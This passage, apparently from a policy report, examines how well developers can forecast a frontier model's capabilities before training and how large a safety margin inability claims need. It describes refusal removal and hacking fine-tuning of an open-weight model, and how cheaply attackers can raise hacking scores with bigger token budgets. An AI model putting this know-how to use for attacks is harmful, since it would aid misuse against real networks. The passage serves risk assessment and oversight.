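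Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to one model and one set of training problems. They leave to future work a law that covers different model sizes and amounts of pretraining. This is the main difficulty for a safety case made before training, because their method needs the early part of the reinforcement learning run, which can't start until there is a pretrained model. The method could help someone decide whether to continue a run.

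Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the curve above, which has a ceiling, with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which never levels off. They trained the open model Qwen3-14B, fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, and continued to step 350, a little under twice the compute. The two curves were almost indistinguishable within the fitted range but separated beyond it. Training on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while training on mathematics and code levelled off. A cautious developer would report the straight-line forecast, since it predicts the stronger model.

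Forecasts for mathematics were more accurate than forecasts for coding and planning. Performance on tasks outside the training problems was even harder to predict. After reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. An inability argument usually concerns tasks the model was not trained on, because a responsible developer does not train its model on attacks.

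The longest successful extrapolation comes from games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play two computer games and predicted performance at up to 100 times the compute. The predictions were accurate when they measured performance by Elo score, as in chess, but failed when they used the average reward in the game. An Elo score only compares one player with another, so a regulator could use it to predict that the next model will beat the last one, which is already expected, but not whether that model can break into a power station. In one of the games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning in arbitrary settings need not follow a scaling law.

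### Skills that take off or stay rare

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found sudden jumps in reinforcement learning too. They trained tiny language models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. After the key has failed a few times, it is better to try another tool, but the researchers made this rare in the training games. They then ran reinforcement learning 210 times. The model learned to switch tools on none of the nine kinds of obstacle in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some but not all in only 19.

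The researchers predicted the chance that the skill would take off by working out how many groups of attempts would contain at least one success with the rare move. About 10 such groups gave a one in ten chance, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave nine in ten.

Suppose a pretrained model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so a run with 2,200 groups would average about 35 successful groups and have an even chance of teaching the skill. A run four times as long would average about 140 and very probably teach it. A tester who gave the pretrained model 100 attempts would most likely have seen no successes. Nobody has shown that the threshold of 35 applies to large models, and even among the tiny models it varied with learning rate and model size. But the calculation shows why a near-zero score before reinforcement learning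 is weak evidence that the model will lack the skill afterwards.

Other studies also suggest that the pretrained model's rare successes matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models which more often solve a problem at least once in several tries generally do better after reinforcement learning. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the outcome depends on the range of behaviour the model can already produce, which loss alone does not capture. Ordinary scores can mislead, as in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), where more fine-tuning on examples substantially raised the scores of Qwen3 models before reinforcement learning but made no difference to their performance afterwards.

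*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared eighteen runs on two pretrained models. Separate runs on the same pretrained model improved on much the same problems, but these problems differed between the two models. Finished models from earlier runs were a better predictor of the gains than anything the researchers could measure beforehand. These results favour making a second forecast between pretraining and post-training, when the developer can count the pretrained model's rare successes directly.

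### Less compute for the same ability

The training plan also states how much compute the run will use, but that figure is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, many of them far less. These include models that were the most capable in the world when they were released. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP since June.

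Kaplan attributes most of the current growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and for generating training data, but little of that would count toward the declared size of the run.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the sources of these gains. They combined the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year and trained the combinations with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two effects multiply, matching a 2025 run in 2019 would have taken about 44 times the compute. The models were tiny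 and the ten benchmarks fairly easy, so the exact figures may not carry over to the frontier. The results still suggest that a reviewer would learn more from the description of the data than from the number of operations.

Small runs may also understate an improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% of compute at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer who tested the design only in small runs would miss the larger benefit, as with fine-tuning on written instructions. A series of proxy runs using the new design would reveal some of the trend.

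Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If AI systems can find better methods in weeks, then by the end of months of pretraining the developer may have a post-training method that nobody had thought of when the regulator read the plan. This is a reason to treat a new method as a material change, meaning one large enough to need fresh approval.

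### What a reviewer should ask about the fitted range

For any of these forecasts, a reviewer can ask which training methods and what range the developer used to fit the law, and whether the planned run falls within them.

A law that linked loss to ability in early 2024 would not have covered o1, whatever its loss and total compute, because the law came from models trained without large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. For o3, a developer could have added o1 to the data, and the method would no longer have been new. But o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and the published laws for language models have held over a factor of two or three. The reviewer has to check pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, because a large increase in one can barely change total compute.

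A reviewer has more to check than for a loss forecast: the pretrained model, the problems used for reinforcement learning, the algorithm, the length of reasoning allowed and the kind of task being forecast. For example, a law fitted to mathematics scores is outside its range when a developer applies it to cyberattacks. A reviewer who checks all of these can still miss something, since few people would have guessed that the precision of the arithmetic in the last layer helps determine how capable a model can become.

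A run that fails the test may still be safe, but the fitted law is no longer evidence of its safety. The developer could repeat its proxy runs with the new method, at sizes close enough to that of the planned run, or leave a margin as large as the biggest known surprise. On Kaplan's figures that margin would be 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and hardly any plan for a new frontier model would have that much room. A smaller model that repeats last year's methods could pass the test easily. But companies compete for the frontier largely by changing their methods and using more of them, so the runs for which a forecast matters most are the least likely to lie inside the range.

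## Measurements of how much a finished model gains from prompting, tools and fine-tuning

A developer could correctly predict what a model will be able to do when training ends and still misjudge what people will later do with it. Long after training, users keep finding better prompts, connecting the model to new tools and writing software that keeps it working for hours. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can also train the model further. The inability argument has to account for these improvements, so the developer needs measurements of how much existing models have gained from them.

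The sources of gain differ in who can use them. Anyone with an account can change the prompt or pay for more running time. Agent software, which runs a model's commands and tracks its progress, takes some skill to write, but people share it freely. Fine-tuning usually requires the weights or the developer's permission.

### Compute-equivalent gain

If a better prompt raises a mathematics score by ten points and a web browser raises a trivia score by five, the scores alone do not show which improvement is larger. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. A researcher scores a model trained with compute C while it uses the technique,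 then finds the compute C′ at which a model without the technique gets the same score:

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

For example, Toolformer was a small model that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took such comparisons from published papers. These are some of their estimates:

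| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
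| Agent software | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a fine-tuned checker | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on puzzles the model wrote itself | Over 22 on programming | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. But researchers tend to publish results from the tests on which their technique does best, and a gain can look huge simply because extra training hardly helps on that test. One estimate, for fine-tuning and majority voting on mathematics problems, was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues call some of their figures implausible. The figure for step-by-step reasoning came from models trained on too little data for their size. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, cite later results in which better-trained models gained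 about 1.5 from step-by-step reasoning on several tasks.

Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so those gains are already part of the finished model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* puts the gain from reasoning models at 10 on certain benchmarks. A developer who added the 2023 figures to a forecast for a reasoning model would count the same improvement twice. The relevant gain for a new model is the one that remains after the developer has finished it.

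### Better software and longer running times

The gain from agent software seems to have shrunk, at least for programming. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of coding tasks, depending on the agent software used. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% with a program of about 100 lines and 77.6% with a much more elaborate one. The survey compares only two programs for the newer model, so a third might do better. Still, a developer who allowed for a 20-point gain from software, based on the older model's range, would probably be allowing too much for this kind of task.

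Running time has become more important. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens per task than testers usually allow. When a model ran short of context space, the software replaced its earlier work with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the trials it was told whether each one was right. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget.

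| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Enlarged budget | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

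The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The two gains in the middle of the table are small partly because the starting budgets were already large, but the HealthBench score barely improved even though its starting budget was tiny. This is probably because a model can run a program to see whether it works but has no comparable way to check medical advice.

Hacking results are easy to check in the same way, and McFadyen and colleagues found large gains on hacking tasks using earlier AISI data. All ten models they compared on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve another 8% or so of the tasks. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which almost any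 attacker could afford.

The token budget used in testing can have a large effect on forecasts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had previously found that the length doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. At that rate, the sevenfold increase from the larger budget equals 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress.

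Newer models also gained more from a larger token budget than older ones. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A forecast made before training may therefore underestimate the next model's gain, because the developer can measure the gain only on existing models. The forecast should at least use a budget that an attacker could afford.

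That budget may need to be very large for long attacks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work. No model completed a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. At the prices AISI paid, a billion tokens would cost between $200 and $1,200. An attacker might pay that for one valuable target, even if it is too much for a tester who has to repeat many tasks.

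Spending more to run a model may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that scores on a set of hacking exercises rose with spending, but scores on a test of investigating attacks did not meaningfully improve. With only one benchmark for each side, regulators don't yet have enough evidence to assume that the difference holds for real networks.

### Fine-tuning by users and thieves

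*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of what a well-funded attacker could add to a finished model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, though not enough to train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. Then they trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

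The biology version of gpt-oss improved a lot, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. The hacking version hardly improved. Other methods, including retrying steps and learning from a stronger model's successes, added no more than four percentage points. gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. Both versions scored no higher than OpenAI's o3 on nearly every test, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level.

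This is encouraging evidence about one model, but smaller open models have gained much more in hacking. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), fine-tuning raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on a set of hacking challenges from 2.0% to 7.7%. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight GPU-hours and no outside help to improve an older open model's score on a high-school hacking competition by more than 40% relative to its starting point.

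Wallace and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning added little because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and most of its remaining failures were general ones, such as poor time management. If so, attackers gain least from fine-tuning models that developers have already trained well as agents. A reviewer could then accept a smaller allowance for fine-tuning, but only if the forecast for the finished model includes the developer's own agent training.

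### What a given amount of compute can reach

Developers can also skip the individual techniques and look at the best scores that anyone has achieved with a given amount of pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues did this in February 2026 with scores for about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and more than 2,000 others that they tested themselves. Most were open-weight models that companies and hobbyists had fine-tuned in many different ways. Instead of the average score at each level of compute, the researchers estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

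score = y<sub>0</sub> + L/(1 + e<sup>−(a + bz)</sup>)

Here z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, y<sub>0</sub> is the lowest score on the curve, y<sub>0</sub> + L is the highest, and a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the curve gives 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark.

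To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted each curve to one period and checked it against the next. The curves were stable on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and the reasoning tests BBH and MuSR. On these, the share of new models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. Later models kept exceeding the curve on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions.

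In a separate calculation based on model size and release date, the attainable MATH score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period covered by the data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Post-training doesn't account for all of this increase, since developers now train small models on much more text. Still, a regulator who had assumed that 13-billion-parameter models would remain poor at mathematics would have been wrong within a few years.

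The stable curves could help with a capability that consists mostly of knowledge. They are weaker evidence about hacking because, as in mathematics, a computer can check the result. The researchers tested each curve only within the range of compute it came from, so its stability is weak evidence about a larger model. They also acknowledge that a new kind of training recipe could raise the attainable score without more compute, and a regulator would learn of this only when models began to exceed the curve. Each curve is designed so that 2% of models exceed it, but a safety case also has to consider the best model anyone can make, which lies above the curve.

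### Calculating a safety margin

Suppose experts judge that a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be dangerous, given today's training methods and elicitation. A developer plans a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which leaves a margin of 10. After release, new agent software brings a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on the dangerous task and longer running times bring a gain of 4. If the two are independent, they multiply to 20. The model then performs like one trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, twice the dangerous amount. To stay below the line, the developer would have had to use less than

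10<sup>26</sup>/(5 × 4) = 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Gains may not multiply in practice, because two techniques can fix the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected as much but had too little data to check. Lifland and colleagues propose a formula that counts the largest gain in full and reduces the others:

total gain = G<sub>1</sub> × G<sub>2</sub><sup>0.6</sup> × G<sub>3</sub><sup>0.36</sup> × …

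The formula ranks the gains from largest to smallest, raises each to an exponent, and multiplies the results. The first exponent is 1, and each later one is 0.6 times the one before. The paper calls the 0.6 arbitrary. In the example, the formula gives 5 × 4<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 11.5, which still uses up the margin.

| How the two gains combine | Total gain | Largest run that stays below the line |
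|---|---|---|
| They multiply | 20 | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| They partly overlap (exponent 0.6) | 11.5 | 8.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| The smaller one adds nothing | 5 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

There is some evidence that the gains from different methods overlap. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports that improved agent software let a model with 20 billion parameters beat one with 120 billion by 16 points on legal tasks when each had a single attempt. With 64 attempts, the larger model led by 4 points. Repeated attempts apparently gave the larger model much of the gain that better software gave the smaller one. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that majority voting, which had helped earlier models with mathematics, added nothing to gpt-oss on a multiple-choice biology test.

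Other evidence suggests that multiplying the gains from separate techniques is sometimes right. Lifland and colleagues mention two kinds of agent software that improved results on one question-answering test by factors of about 4 and 400, and by about 1,800 together. Those estimates rest on very few data points. The developer can settle part of the question by applying the techniques together to its last model and measuring the combined gain. Until it does, a cautious reviewer should multiply the gains and add a margin, because newer models tend to gain more.

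The calculation also depends on how experts set the line. If they tested models with good agent software and large budgets, the margin only has to cover later improvements. If they tested a bare model with a small budget, the margin also has to cover techniques that already exist.

### How long the margin has to last

The margin must cover the period from the experts' measurements, taken before training, until nobody can use the model any more. If elicitation improves by a factor r each year and the period lasts T years, the margin must be at least r<sup>T</sup>. Lifland and colleagues estimated from papers up to 2023 that r was about 10. With six months of training and testing and a year of service, the margin would have to be 10<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 32. If r were 3, a margin of about 5 would be enough.

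Nobody has a reliable figure for r. Lifland and colleagues say that their analysis contains a lot of guesswork and that better forecasts need experiments. Some of the early gains could also happen only once. Majority voting, for instance, is an obvious idea, and Davidson and colleagues doubted that anyone would find a much better way to choose among answers.

The problem is easier if test results have an expiry date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of leading AI companies, advises developers to leave a margin for better techniques or to treat test results as valid for a limited time. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do both. It can retest the model every few months with the latest software, watch for dangerous uses, and withdraw the model if the margin runs out.

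Once a company has published the weights, it can do none of this. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testers of open models should consider the ways a malicious user could modify them, including fine-tuning. But a test covers only the methods available at the time, while people may keep improving a published model for years, so T in the formula has no fixed end. The danger from an old model may fade as defenders repair the flaws it can exploit, but no developer can promise that when it submits a training plan.

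Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. If a company's servers are easy to break into, its margin should be as wide as for an open model, even if it never plans to release the weights. Better security would therefore let a company justify a larger training run.

### Whether a wide margin would block every useful model

The techniques that a margin of 20 or 30 accounts for also help honest users. In the example, a model trained with slightly less than 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would eventually perform like one trained with slightly less than 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers may object that the margin would rule out every model worth building, but they would give up only the capability above the danger line, which the rule is meant to prevent, and would have to wait for the rest. This reply is weaker when a technique helps mainly with the dangerous task, as fine-tuning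 on hacking challenges might.

A developer might also try to widen the margin in one subject by removing data. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data before it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained on the full amount. Stricter filtering might work, but a reviewer should not credit a developer with a wider margin just because it plans to use less of the worrying data.

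For the most capable models, the objection is correct. OpenAI has treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having reached its High level in biology. A planned successor with more biological skill would have no margin left in biology, however small a margin the regulator allowed. The developer could still ask for permission to train it, but would have to argue that its safeguards and security will contain a dangerous model.

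## The record of past forecasts of frontier models

A developer could also set its margin by checking how far off earlier forecasts were. Most published forecasts predict the best score that any company's model will reach by some date. A safety case needs a forecast for one planned model, based on that model's training plan, and very few of those are public. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's loss and its performance on short programming problems are the only well-known ones for a frontier model. Companies probably make similar forecasts before most large training runs, but they don't have to publish the results.

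In some ways a developer should find its own model easier to forecast, since it knows the compute, data and methods that outsiders have to guess. But a single model's score is harder to forecast in that it depends more on luck than the best score in the field, which several companies compete to set and one disappointing run hardly changes. Errors in past forecasts of the field's best score are therefore only a rough substitute for the record a reviewer would want, which is one of forecasts for individual models.

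### Forecasts that were too low

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

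Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but some still fell short. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, which Todd counts as more than three years early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best model had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three fell within the stated range and two were much too low.

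Todd gives two reasons. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misread low scores. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double with each generation. A score of 2% then rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72% over the next seven generations. A forecaster who extended the first step in a straight line would expect 16% instead of 72%. Dangerous-capability scores are often low when a developer writes its safety case, so the developer could easily make the same mistake.

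The largest miss was on a task AI had never done, solving a famous open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to do this in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

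Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on the forecast a regulator would have cared about most. They expected 62% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag hacking exercises, and the best model scored 82%.

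### METR's trend in task length

The most widely used trend is the growth of METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs a model on the tasks several times and fits a curve that can be written like this:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

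P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which P is 50%), and k sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time, so its "80% horizon" is one hour.

In March 2025 METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table extends that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and compares the result with later measurements.

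| Model | Horizon on the seven-month trend | Measured horizon | Measured, as a multiple of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.1 hours | about 12 hours | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | at most 8 hours | about a work week | about 5 or more |

The last measurement comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The measurements are uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, but for the first four models in the table even the bottom of the range is above the trend.

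An exponential curve was still the right shape, but the rate was wrong, and a forecaster could have chosen several rates from the same data. When METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January with more tasks, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at those rates gives horizons of about 19, 37 and 92 hours a year later. The actual horizon was around 40 hours, so the middle rate did best, but nobody had a strong reason to prefer it in January.

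In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes revising a forecast because of one surprising model. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. Opus 4.6 appeared in February, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. By November, the measured horizon was closer to the January forecast than to the March one.

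Part of the trouble is how horizons are measured. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though neither model had changed. People had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported a correction to its statistical model that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

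Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult than shorter ones, so a model's time horizon can rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rise from GPT-4, whose horizon was under 4 minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore have required little improvement in ability. This unevenness does not explain the growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

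### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best model would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by the middle of 2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. Outside forecasters also predicted too high a score, with a median of 88% for the end of 2025 against a result of 81%.

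Lifland and Kokotajlo also found an error in their graph of time horizons. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the forecasting model behind it. A reviewer who had only the graph would have wrongly concluded that the method overestimated the pace of progress.

Ryan Greenblatt had thought it plausible that AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that this had not happened. GPT-5's time horizon was then measured at 2.3 hours, so the eight-hour figure was 3.5 times too high, though only 2.2 times too high on METR's revised tasks.

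AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions and had settled five by August. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four were too optimistic about AI, including Elon Musk's prediction that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is a small collection of unusually bold claims, so its failure rate does not apply to careful forecasts. It does show that company leaders' forecasts can be too high when they talk to the public and to investors. A company that needs a permit has the opposite incentive, so its forecasts might be too low.

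Another objection is that the trends overstate what AI can do outside tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI handles their internal research work. An extrapolation from benchmark scores put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Some of the gap may exist because some internal tasks were impossible to complete, or because Anthropic's models were ahead of the other two companies'. Naam discusses both possibilities.

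Even if Naam is right, a developer could not simply divide its forecast by 100. Breaking into a company's network is also messy work, so the benchmarks may well exaggerate how close AI is to doing it alone. But some parts of an attack, such as finding a flaw in published code, closely resemble the benchmark tasks.

### Two models above their companies' trends

A single model can depart from a trend that holds for the whole field. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On the company's version of the Epoch index, scores rose by 15.7 points a year up to Opus 4.6, then at a rate of 67.4 points a year from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The second rate is 4.28 times the first, so two months of progress at that rate equal more than eight months at the earlier one.

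That figure is probably too high. On Anthropic's chart the two models score about 153 and 161, and a gain of eight points would have taken about six months at the earlier pace. The speed-up also falls to 1.86 if the faster trend starts one model earlier, at Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. Still, even a forecaster with all of Anthropic's past scores who extended the trend to April would have predicted about 156, five points too low. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to its researchers' own discoveries and withheld the details.

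Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also scored above trend, on Google's internal capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. The developer decides both before training starts, so a forecast based on the training plan, unlike one based on the calendar, could have allowed for them. Mythos Preview's gains are harder to allow for because they came from new research.

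The pace of discovery may be changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research. A margin that suits one company may therefore be too small for another.

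### Inability claims that lapsed

Until 2025, developers could usually argue that their models lacked the skill to give serious help with biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse and theft because it could no longer rule out that the model could give such help, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's tests had ruled this out for every earlier Claude model, including the most recent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months before.

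OpenAI's argument stopped applying two months later, when the company decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT Agent as having reached OpenAI's High level in biology. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public amid concern about its hacking skills. Google's inability claim about its research still stands, though Google also reports that AI is automating parts of the work.

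These cases give little support to a developer who cites a long series of safe models as evidence about the next one. Anthropic had such a series until Claude Opus 4. The companies also learned that a series had ended by testing finished models, which were already on their servers. If permission to train Claude Opus 4 had depended on a forecast that it would pass the biology tests, the forecast would have been proved wrong only after training.

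Not every lapse of the inability argument should be counted as a forecasting error, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have expected them, and both had prepared safeguards in advance. Neither company published a forecast made before training, so outsiders can see that the argument no longer held but can't check whether the developer had expected this.

### Why outsiders cannot build the record themselves

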